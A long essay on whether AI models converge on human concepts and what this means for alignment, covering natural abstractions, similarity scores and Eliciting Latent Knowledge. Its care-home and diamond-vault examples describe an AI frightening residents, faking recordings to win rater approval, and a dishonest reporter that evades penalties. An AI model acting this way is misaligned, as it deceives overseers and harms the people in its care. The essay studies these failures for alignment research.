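### Clusters and coordinates

Kulveit describes concepts as clusters in "thingspace", an imaginary space in which every thing is a point and its properties are the coordinates. One commenter objected that things can form a cluster in one space and not in another. Two nearly black colours, one with a trace of red and the other with a trace of green, are close together if the coordinates are the amounts of red, green and blue light. If one coordinate is hue, they are a third of the colour wheel apart. The commenter concluded that natural clusters require a natural space, but Kulveit's hypothesis doesn't need a natural space, because different learners might use similar spaces for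 accidental reasons.

A defender of natural abstractions replied that the research uses information theory to avoid choosing a space. If we draw dots from two bell-shaped clouds, then smoothly bend and stretch the plane until no clusters are visible, the shortest rule that describes the dots will still include two sources. We can use that rule to guess fairly well which source each dot came from.

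This example is weaker than it looks, because smoothly and reversibly stretching the line can also turn a mix of two bell curves into a single bell curve. Someone who saw only the result would have no reason to suspect two sources. To recover the two sources, a learner has to treat some stretchings as simpler than others, and that choice is much like choosing a space.

Judgements of simplicity also depend on vocabulary. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, make a related point using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. "Grue" sounds contrived to us, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" just as awkwardly, as grue if observed before 2050 and bleen otherwise. Our own words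 might need similarly contrived definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental in the world.

The defence works better for natural latents, which always concern at least two parts of the world. If both parts contain information about the same source, a reversible change of coordinates within either part doesn't change how much information it contains about the other. The latent therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates within each part, but it still depends on how we divide the world into parts, which is the point Wentworth and Jenner disagreed on.

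### Two cameras and a pixel game

An older essay, *Abstractions are not Natural*, goes further than Kulveit and attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities among the learners. It gives the example of two systems that explore the same world with the same goals and are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first forms the concept "blue".

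The essay grants that this wouldn't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a defender can say that the inputs differed. But the defender may then need more excuses of the same kind. The learners' environments must also be similar, because someone who has never come across a computer has no concept of a laptop. Their physical limits must be similar too, because a spider could be exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history without forming the concept "Bulgaria".

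To show that goals matter too, the essay describes a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One system scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it could store a separate rule for each of the 36 squares, but if its program has to be short, it will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Another system, with the same limit on program length, scores points for black squares in the central 4 × 4 block and white squares around the rim, so it will probably use "middle" and "rim". These concepts don't help in the first game. The middle contains 8 of the 18 squares in each half, so knowing that a square is in the middle doesn't help determine which half it is in.

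If defenders excuse every such case, they are claiming only that minds converge when they have similar sensors, environments, limits and goals, which is close to the trivial point that identical systems have identical concepts.

In the comments, a defender of the hypothesis rejected most of these excuses for a failure to converge. The defender agreed that learners need to interact with mostly the same environment, but argued that different sensors only mean learners must be more capable before they converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they found both concepts useful once they had the science. The defender did not accept differences in goals and pressures as an excuse. If highly capable systems whose goals rewarded general-purpose abilities failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis, even if their goals differed. Such systems could in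 principle manage without natural abstractions, but they would need exponentially more computation or data.

The players of the pixel game are too limited to count by this standard. Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same board. The first player would then have to predict the second's moves, which would give it a reason to learn "middle" and "rim".

In the case of the cameras, the defence is right that a capable experimenter can overcome a poor sensor. Suppose that a blue surface and a yellow one look the same shade of grey to the black-and-white camera. If the system can only watch, and nothing else it sees separates the two surfaces, it can't tell them apart, however intelligent it is. But in the essay, both systems can interact with the world. The system with the black-and-white camera could hold a piece of coloured glass in front of its lens and notice that one surface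 darkens more than the other. With a prism, it could go on to discover wavelength.

Yet this experimenter discovers wavelength, which is different from "blue." Wavelength varies continuously, and where blue ends and green begins depends a great deal on human eyes and languages. To find that boundary, the system would have to study people. The essay makes a similar point about honeybees, which dance to tell other bees where to find nectar. Humans can understand the dances, but only because some people wanted to and spent years working at it. It seems misleading to call this natural convergence.

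Current models that learn from a fixed collection of photographs or text can only observe, not experiment. If such a model lacks a concept, a defender of the hypothesis can reasonably blame its inputs. By the same reasoning, a concept shared by two such models provides little support for the hypothesis if they also share their inputs.

*Abstractions are not Natural* describes three results that would change its author's mind. The first is an abstraction that survives changes in sensors, pressures and goals. The second is a proof that agents can achieve their goals only by using a certain set of abstractions. The third, suggested by the researcher Alex Altair, is a measure of similarity under which small changes in a system's goals produce only small changes in its concepts.

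Some commenters thought that the counting numbers already meet the first demand. The essay includes an offer, made "in a combative mood", to design a system that lacks any abstraction a defender can name. This standard for a counterexample is too low, since a thermostat lacks the concept of number and nobody takes this as evidence that numbers are peculiar to humans.

### What a shared pattern is about

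Suppose a state inside a model occurs whenever the model sees a dog. In poor light, a horse sometimes causes it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case the model makes a mistake about the horse, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, in which case the model is right both times. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Counting the causes of the state doesn't solve it, since the horse is as much a cause as the dog.

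In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the problem to the Platonic representation hypothesis. Two models could have the same pattern of similarities because both represent dogs, or because both represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. From the match, we can tell that they organise their inputs alike, but not what either represents.

On one popular view in philosophy, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In the classical version, evolution supplies the function, so language models, which didn't evolve, would represent nothing. The same would be true of a molecule-for-molecule copy of you that lightning assembled by chance in a swamp. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which a state can also acquire its function through learning, if the state helps the system succeed. Whether a state represents dogs then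 depends partly on what later stages of processing do with it.

To convince Landau and Keren, researchers would therefore have to find the states that carry content, trace how other components use them, and explain how they contribute to success and failure at particular tasks. Landau and Keren think work on the internal mechanisms of language models could in principle provide this evidence.

They mainly object to the claim that models are converging on reality itself. They acknowledge that Huh and colleagues can also be read more modestly, as saying that models converge on a shared statistical description of whatever generates their data, and the objection is much weaker against that reading. It is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a shared concept as a target. A designer who finds a "happiness" state in two models needs to know whether it also covers the fixed grin of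 someone in pain. Researchers can test for grins, or for horses in poor light, and rule out wrong interpretations one at a time, but they can only test for the cases they think of.

*Reality and Practice*, another 2026 paper, accepts the evidence for convergence and the mathematics, but objects that the mathematics is purely relational. The derivation by Huh and colleagues ends in pointwise mutual information, which only measures which things tend to occur together, and nothing in it requires a Platonic reality behind the data. The paper draws instead on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that the members of a category need not share any one feature and may only resemble each other in overlapping ways, as relatives do. In its account, vision and language match because people use them together, within the limits that physics sets. The shared pattern would then reflect human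 practice at one time. If so, models trained on writing from different centuries should agree more about stones than about marriage, which depends more on human practice.

### Data from one species on one planet

Ramidi and Scharp review many studies and conclude that models of text, images and sound, and recordings of brain activity, share a structure. They deny that this structure reveals the fundamental level of reality. The word "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese models, although dragons don't exist. Even words that apply to real things, such as "hot" and "cold", may describe us as much as the world, since the same lukewarm water feels cold to a warmed hand and hot to a cooled one.

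Their own explanation is that models pick up patterns in human experience. Things we experience together, such as mountains and trails, also appear together in what we write and photograph. The recordings also suit our senses, both in their colours and in other ways. Image compression discards details that people tend not to notice, photographers usually shoot from eye level, and microphones and audio formats are designed around human hearing.

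Phillip Isola, senior author of the Platonic hypothesis paper, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". Ramidi and Scharp could reply that humans produced all of the data behind both kinds of model. Huh and colleagues grant that differences between sensors limit convergence, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

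The disagreement is smaller than the references to Plato suggest. Ramidi and Scharp think that patterns in the world cause the patterns in our experience, which in turn cause the patterns in the data. They object to the word "fundamental", but whether a concept is fundamental matters little for alignment. Dogs and leashes aren't fundamental, and a designer would still be glad if every capable AI had a reliable concept of either. The designer needs to know whether a system that didn't learn from human records would still form the concept.

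Ramidi and Scharp propose using simulated worlds with a known structure to test how far the shared structure depends on human conditions. Researchers could generate images, sounds and descriptions from the same simulation, train separate models on them, and check whether each model recovers the structure. They could then add noise to one kind of data, or remove some of it, and see when the agreement breaks down. Ramidi and Scharp also suggest comparing models trained on data from different cultures, and comparing models with the brains of other primates. The cultural comparison would vary language and customs, but people in all cultures have similar eyes and live on the same planet. The comparison with other primates is a harder test, though they also have two forward-facing eyes and live among objects of about our size.

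## The view that a shared concept is not yet a target

Suppose all of these tests went well, and every capable AI turned out to have every concept people have, whatever its sensors and training. An AI would then have the concept of a person being well, along with the concepts of seeming well, saying that one is well, and scoring highly on a wellbeing survey. A designer who wants the AI to make people well would still have to tell these concepts apart inside the AI and connect the right one to what the AI does.

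### What convergence would solve

*The Pointers Problem* explains the difficulty using an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and always picks the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The person's utility depends on the true values of latent variables in the model, such as a neighbour's happiness.

The person never works out the whole model but fills in parts of it when a decision requires them, much as a computer program can put off a calculation until it needs the result. This is how someone can value the happiness of a stranger they will never meet or think about. None of their choices affects the stranger, so an AI could watch every choice they ever make without learning that they care. Many values can't be inferred from behaviour, even when that behaviour is perfectly rational.

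Having the person rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results doesn't help much. The person can't foresee everything an action will lead to, and their model of the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit the model at all. A medieval farmer, for example, could hardly have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering.

In Wentworth's full statement, the pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and to explain what "correspond" means and how to turn the correspondence into an objective for an AI. Sometimes no correspondence exists, as with ghosts and perpetual motion machines. But "tree" refers to a real pattern, because examining one tree tells us about others, and Wentworth thinks even an alien with a radically different model could recognise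 it.

Full convergence would ensure that the AI's model contains something corresponding to the human variable. If the shared concepts were also directions in the AI's activation space, the correspondence would be simple enough for a probe to capture. The designer would still have to identify which of the AI's many variables is the right one and make the AI act on it.

### Three concepts that fit the same labels

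Suppose an AI helps run a care home. Raters watch recordings of the residents, including their answers when a nurse asks how they are, and mark each case as good or bad. The designer wants the AI to aim at "the resident is well", but it might instead learn from the labels to aim at "the resident would say they are well" or "the rater approves". All three concepts help predict what happens in a care home, so any capable model would probably have them.

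The raters label 10,000 cases, and in 9,900 of them the three concepts give the same answer. In another 70, the resident is unwell but politely says that they are fine, and the rater approves. In the last 30, the resident is unwell and admits it, but the rater misses this and approves. Since the labels are the raters' verdicts, "the rater approves" fits all 10,000 cases. "The resident would say so" fits 9,970, and "the resident is well", which is the concept the designer wants, fits only 9,900.

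The designer could throw out the 100 awkward cases, but then all three concepts would fit perfectly and the labels would give no reason to choose any of them. The choice matters once the AI starts to compare plans:

| Plan | Resident is well | Resident would say so | Rater approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the care | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Frighten residents out of complaining | 20% | 97% | 96% |
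| Fake the recordings | 20% | 21% | 99% |

An AI that maximises the chance that the resident is well will improve the care. If it maximises the chance that the resident would say they are well, it will frighten them into saying so, and if it maximises the rater's approval, it will fake the recordings.

Suppose we train a second model whose concepts match the first model's perfectly. We can translate "the resident is well" from one model to the other, and the two versions will agree on every case, including the faked recordings. But the same is true of "the resident would say so" and "the rater approves". If we initially thought the AI was equally likely to have learned each of the three, the models' agreement shouldn't change our minds.

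Subtracting averages, the usual way to get a concept direction, doesn't single out one of them either. Suppose each model's vectors have one entry per concept, which is 1 if the concept applies and −1 if it doesn't. Without the awkward cases, the good cases average (1, 1, 1) and the bad ones (−1, −1, −1), so the direction between them points equally along all three concepts. In either model, a probe that uses this direction follows the sign of the majority of entries. It rejects the faked recordings, whose vector is (−1, −1, 1), but wrongly accepts the frightened residents, whose vector is (−1, 1, 1).

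Disagreement between the models would be more informative. If one model's probe had learned "the resident is well" and the other's "the rater approves", the probes would classify the faked recordings differently, and someone could investigate. But models that can easily represent the same concepts, and are trained on the same labels, will probably learn the same one.

The designer could also stage some faked recordings, label them correctly and add them to the training data. This should help against every kind of fakery the designer can think of. It's much harder to see how to handle tampering that no human would recognise.

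### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses this harder case. In its example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

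Some of those actions will be too complicated for anyone to follow. They might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera. A comment on *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, points out that an AI might end up preferring such plans because it is easier to control what the camera records than to control everything else in the room.

If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show when a screen is in front of it, something inside the predictor must represent the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the right answers only for simple cases where they are confident about what happened, so the designer has to hope that the reporter will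 also answer honestly in hard cases.

Two very different reporters could come out of this training.

- The **direct translator** computes the human's variables from the predictor's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for each position in space, recording what is there. The reporter finds the position that contains the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

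The translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the simple cases, so training does not favour the translator. If people make any mistakes in the labels, training will favour the simulator, which copies the mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two possible worlds. The diamond is safe in one, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show it in place. The footage is the same in both, so the human simulator must give the same answers.

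The human simulator also meets the theory of natural latents' standard for a shared concept, which is that some function maps the AI's variables to the human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that a search for any mapping from the AI's model to the human's might return the simulator, which translates the observations correctly and then fills in everything else as a human would.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of getting better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then report what really happened. AI assistants could teach the operator more science so that they can set up and label subtler kinds of tampering. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best, but that model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people could use it to label only the footage.

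Convergence would help a great deal with that last difficulty, since every good model would keep a variable for diamonds. But the designer would still have to make sure the reporter uses that variable.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Christiano and colleagues first consider penalising complexity to separate the two reporters when the labels can't. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to specify where each human concept is in the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in much the same terms as people do, the translator should be far simpler. But if it represents the world as atoms or fields, the translator may need several layers of definitions to define a diamond in those terms, and could become more complex than the simulator.

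This is probably the best argument that convergence would help us choose among concepts. If all good predictors represented diamonds in a simple way, the translator would be simple too.

Yet full convergence would also simplify the human simulator. "What a person would believe" is a useful concept too, and a language model needs something like it to predict what people write. A reporter attached to such a model could use the representation of human reasoning already in the language model instead of building one. It's then unclear whether a pointer to the diamond would be simpler than a pointer to a belief about the diamond.

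Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator relies on the details of one predictor, so it should produce gibberish when attached to another, whereas the simulator only needs to find the footage and should work with almost any predictor. On this proposal, a reporter that transfers easily between models is *more* suspicious, while the argument from convergence treats transfer as a good sign. If the predictors had fully converged, the translator would also transfer once we had matched their coordinates, so transfer would not be evidence either way.

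"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes ways around this penalty too. A dishonest reporter could memorise what its own predictor looks like and deliberately give nonsense answers when attached to any other. The report presents penalising computation time as more promising, since the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is and an honest reporter can just look it up. Whether this gives the honest reporter a big enough advantage depends on finding training questions that are hard enough for the dishonest one, which the report leaves open.

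These counterexamples show that training could produce the simulator, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, and reject a method if they can describe one plausible way it fails. They also treat the correspondence between the AI's concepts and ours as only one part of the problem, and are unsure whether it makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. The other main part is that a predictor might contain learned processes with goals of their own.

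### Alignment by default

Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* described a more hopeful possibility, that ordinary deep learning could produce an aligned AI without any special method. He gave this a chance of about 10%. The route has two stages.

1. A network trains only to predict, and ends up with a simple internal representation of human values.
2. Further training on data about what people want leads the system to use this representation as its target.

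Wentworth gives the first stage a 70% chance. Researchers have found networks in which a single neuron or direction responds to trees, and he takes this as a sign that "tree" is a natural abstraction. He thinks "human" is one too. Humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, so he expects a good summary of humans to include their values.

Even if the first stage succeeds, the second has only a 10–20% chance of success. Any data about what people want, such as the raters' verdicts in the care home, is a proxy for their values. Normally a learner with enough data will discover the proxy and aim at that. But if the data is noisy, the learner may not be able to distinguish the proxy from the values themselves, and may use its representation of human values because it already has one that fits well enough. Wentworth describes this as using a model of human values as a proxy for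 our proxy.

The data therefore has to be good enough to lead the learner to human values, but not so good that it reveals how people collected it. Wentworth admits that there may be no such range of data quality. In the care home, we can estimate how large the range would be. Suppose that raters also press the wrong button at random in 5% of cases. "The rater approves" then fits the labels better than "the resident is well" only in the 1% of cases where the two differ, and each of these provides about 3.8 bits of evidence on average. If describing the raters' habits takes 100 more bits than describing wellbeing, a learner that trades off fit against simplicity will prefer wellbeing until it has seen about 26 such cases, or about 2,600 labels. More data than that makes the outcome worse, because the learner will then prefer the raters' approval.

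But if the AI already has a compact concept of what raters approve of, the extra description might take only 10 bits, and the window would then close after about 260 labels. Wentworth's first stage is more likely if models converge on human values, but the second stage is harder if they also converge on everything else about humans, including how they rate things.

Developers will also try different training methods and keep the systems that seem to behave well. Wentworth expects this to be the main way the plan fails, because it selects systems for looking aligned, even if none of them intends to deceive anyone. If the plan did work, nobody could be sure that it had, but the result would be about as good as one could hope for. The AI would pursue a basically correct model of human values, so it could help design its successor without compounding errors. Wentworth thinks most alternative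 schemes would at best pursue an approximation of those values. He estimates the plan's long-run chance of working at about 5%.

### Retargeting the search

The 2022 essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, also by Wentworth, replaces the hope that training will pick the right target with direct surgery on the network. He calls the plan "Just Retarget the Search". Using very good tools for reading a network's internals, the designer would:

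1. find the AI's internal concept for the intended target, such as human values or what the user intends;
2. find the part of the AI that searches for ways to achieve goals;
3. rewire the search so that the concept is its goal.

If this worked, the designer would no longer have to worry that training had given the AI some other goal, which would be a big improvement on steering. In the care home, the search would score plans by the concept "the resident is well", so a plan to fake the recordings would score badly however much the raters liked it.

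The designer would still need to know which concept is "the resident is well". Wentworth acknowledges that the plan doesn't solve the problem of choosing the right target, and that aiming a superintelligence at almost the right one would be fatal. He suspects that "user intention" would be easier to express in the AI's terms than "human values". He also expects that the designer would have to build the target out of the AI's concepts, rather than find it ready-made, and repeat the rewiring as training continues. Another essay, *the pointer resolution problem*, adds that even if an AI has concepts for the things we care about, they might be very fuzzy.

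The plan also assumes that the AI contains a search process that can take any goal. One commenter doubted this, because a system that can run 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. The search must therefore consist mostly of choosing which few plans to consider, and the heuristics for choosing them may be specific to the old goal. For example, a chess program's heuristics pick out positions that are promising for winning, and they would be nearly useless if someone retargeted the program to collect as many pawns as possible.

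Wentworth replied that a general search can produce its own shortcuts. In a maze, for instance, we can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to any exit as a rough guide for reaching it. He also noted that people can plan an office one week and find housing for thirteen visitors the next. The commenter accepted that an AI could work like this, but still expected real systems to rely more on habits tuned to their training. Both positions seem reasonable, and convergence of concepts does little to settle which is right, because two models could represent care homes identically and yet only one of them might have a search process that anyone could retarget.

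### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts both that AI concepts will match human ones and that anyone can aim an AI at human concepts. He has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and thought it very likely that almost nothing inside GPT-3 would translate into comprehensible human thinking.

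In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this belief accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable if natural abstraction basically failed. People could not even give an AI reliable instructions in that case, because it would have no faithful version of what their words mean. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own alien version of "human", and might replace us with something that fitted the description but used fewer resources. Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right about the concepts at 10–20%.

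Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his list. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, and he expects some match between an AI's concepts and ours wherever a concept only serves to predict the natural world. He expects a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". An AI that doesn't experience effort might have no such category, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

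Other readers of the *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* exchange questioned how much follows from this. Lucius Bushnaq argued that a system which predicts people will need a concept of what they say they value, even if they don't live up to it, much as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. This is a good reply to the claim that the AI would lack the concept, but the AI would have it as a fact about humans, and the argument gives no reason to think the AI would adopt it as its own goal. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that two people's reflective concepts also differ somewhat and asked how much difference is too much, but nobody in the exchange gave a number.

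Yudkowsky's other worry would remain even if the concepts matched perfectly. He doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if that direction has a fairly short translation into the AI's own concepts. He guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this. Wentworth answered that they probably don't disagree about it much, since he doesn't expect training to do this either. He puts his hope in techniques such as retargeting the search, and he expects the most dangerous systems to come only after another advance about as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

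## How far representations agree, and at what level of detail

Wentworth and Yudkowsky were mostly guessing about how AI systems will represent the world. Researchers can measure how far any two existing models agree by giving both the same inputs and scoring how similar their representations are. Many such scores exist, and two models that agree well on one may agree poorly on another. Much of the recent dispute about the Platonic representation hypothesis is about which score to use and how to interpret it.

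### Three scores worked by hand

Suppose a vision model receives photographs of a husky, a wolf, a poodle, a taxi and a bus, and a language model receives a caption for each. To keep the arithmetic short, assume each model represents each input as a single number.

| | Husky | Wolf | Poodle | Taxi | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| Language model | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 11 |

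The vision model puts the husky next to the wolf because they look alike, while the language model puts it next to the poodle because people write about both as dogs.

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. With k = 1, the husky scores 0 because its nearest neighbour is the wolf in one model and the poodle in the other. The poodle also scores 0 because its nearest neighbour is the wolf in one model and the husky in the other. The wolf, taxi and bus each score 1 because their nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The overlap is the average over the five items, 3/5 = 0.6.

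With k = 2, all three animals score 1, because each has the other two as its neighbours in both models. The taxi and the bus each score 1/2, so the average overlap is now 4/5 = 0.8. The taxi's second neighbour is the poodle in the vision model and the wolf in the language model. Neither is much like a taxi, and they count as its neighbours only because there are so few items to choose from.

Two unrelated models would have an average overlap of k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. With five items, that is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2, so the higher score is no stronger evidence of agreement than the lower one.

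*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) uses all the distances. We rank the distances between the ten possible pairs in each model from shortest to longest, then compute the correlation between the two rankings. The distance from husky to poodle, for instance, is the fourth shortest in the vision model and the shortest in the language model. The correlation is 0.67.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares tables of similarities. We subtract each model's average, which is 5 in both cases, and multiply the results for every pair of items, including each item with itself. This gives a table K for the vision model and a table L for the language model. CKA then measures how well the tables match:

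CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = 81² / 94² ≈ 0.74.

Large entries dominate these sums, and here they mostly reflect the gap between animals and vehicles, which is similar in both models. RSA gives every pair's rank the same weight, so differences in how the models arrange the animals lower its score more. RSA for the three animals alone is −0.5. Two models can therefore score fairly well on a whole collection while arranging part of it quite differently.

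### One or two neighbours in ten

Huh and colleagues mainly used neighbour overlap with k = 10. They first gave 78 vision models the same 1,000 photographs of places and separately tested each model on 19 classification tasks. Models that did well on many tasks agreed with one another more than models that did well on few.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but the weaker models may have disagreed partly because they were trained on such different images. Sixty of the 78 models were fairly small networks, nearly all trained on different collections of images, some of them synthetic.

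Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each item, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model. The score was the fraction of neighbors that appeared in both lists, averaged over all items. They calculated it for every pair of layers and kept the highest score for each pair of models. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models, and the best pairs scored about 0.16.

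A score of 0.16 means that, on average, a photograph and its caption share one or two of their ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, so the models clearly have something in common. But identical representations would score 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that CKA, the first measure tried, showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. The paper argues that CKA is too strict, since it hardly matters whether two models agree on how far an orange is from Bill Gates. That is a sensible reason to compare nearest neighbours instead. But the researchers chose their score after seeing which ones showed the trend, so other people needed to check the choice.

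### Scores that rise without any agreement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models could get higher similarity scores without having more similar representations.

CKA scores also depend on width, the number of entries in a model's vectors. A vector with thousands of random entries has a large product with itself and a comparatively small one with any other random vector. If two models produce such vectors, the tables of products that CKA compares both have large numbers where an item is paired with itself and small ones everywhere else, so they match even though the models have nothing in common. When there are d entries per vector and n items, the chance level of CKA grows roughly as d/n while d is much smaller than n. With 1,024 items and 1,024 independent random entries per vector, it would be about 0.5.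 Real representations vary along fewer independent directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to be higher in wider models.

Neighbour overlap mostly avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on the width of the vectors. The researcher chooses both k and n.

The other reason is the search over layers. Two models with two layers each have four pairs of layers to compare, but a model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768. Suppose chance scores for layer pairs are independent, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of four would average about 0.06 and the best of 768 about 0.08. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effect is smaller in practice, but reporting the best score still favours deeper models. Deeper models are usually wider too, which compounds the problem.

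The remedy Gröger and colleagues propose is to find out what score a pair of models would get by chance and correct for it:

1. Compute the score in the usual way, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, using the same shuffle in every layer, and compute the whole thing again. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
3. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled ones in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
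4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below the threshold. Perfect agreement still counts as 1.

For example, suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.40, while a large model has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A correlation measures how steadily a score rises, so a high correlation is compatible with the small rise that Huh and colleagues saw.

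They also checked whether models agree on how far away the near neighbours are, and found no agreement after calibration. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agree on all distances must agree on neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold.

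### What happens when there are more items to choose from

Which items count as near depends on what else is in the collection, as the taxi and the poodle showed. In a collection of 1,024 items from across Wikipedia, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested how the overlap changes when each model has closer matches to choose from.

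They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections, called galleries. The vision model was DINOv2, which learned from images without text, and the language model was OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. The overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items in the gallery to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

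One example is a photograph of a car. In a small gallery, the vision model and the language model may both pick the only other car. In a large gallery, they pick different cars, both reasonable choices. The vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, whatever the angle.

An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, since ten neighbours are a tiny fraction of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, however large the gallery. Many of the remaining matches were also near-duplicates that their filtering had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels to one side.

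The fall is meaningful because it does not occur in all pairs of models. When Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on two vision models or two language models, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so models of the same kind still agree about fine distinctions.

The overlap between image and text neighbourhoods hardly changes when k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, is always 1% of the collection. That is about ten items in the original collection and 150,000 in the largest. A neighbourhood of 150,000 might contain most of the vehicles, or most of the dogs, so the original result still holds if we read it as being about broad categories.

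Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because keeping k fixed while adding items compares the models over shorter and shorter distances. On COCO photographs, they found that the typical overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. When they changed k in proportion to the number of images, the overlap was nearly stable for k = 10 and k = 100.

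Comparing overlaps from collections of different sizes can mislead, but that doesn't show that models agree on fine detail. Koepke and colleagues describe a larger collection as a finer test, and both they and Shi and colleagues found that the result depends on the models. When the number of images doubled, the overlap fell by about a third for vision–language pairs, about an eighth for pairs of vision models, and barely at all for copies of one language model trained from different random starts.

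The score also works best when images and captions match one to one, as does the derivation by Huh and colleagues. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with several generated images for each text and several generated captions for each image. When they added extra images, an image's nearest neighbour was often another picture made from the same text, while the text's nearest neighbour was a different text. This lowered the overlap even when they counted any image or caption from the right source as a match. Some of the disagreement measured with neighbour overlap therefore comes from how densely each kind of data covers the world.

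### Measuring against models of the same kind

A score of 0.16 or 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what score indicates good agreement. Koepke and colleagues therefore compared vision–language pairs with pairs of vision models. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and had a language model write captions of various lengths for them.

The table gives the agreement between images and text as a share of the agreement between vision models, which serves as a ceiling. I calculated the last row by dividing the reported score for images and text, 0.79, by the score for the vision models that agreed least, 0.94.

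| Score | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA, all images | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, images within one category | 77–85% |
| RSA, averages of the categories | about 84% |

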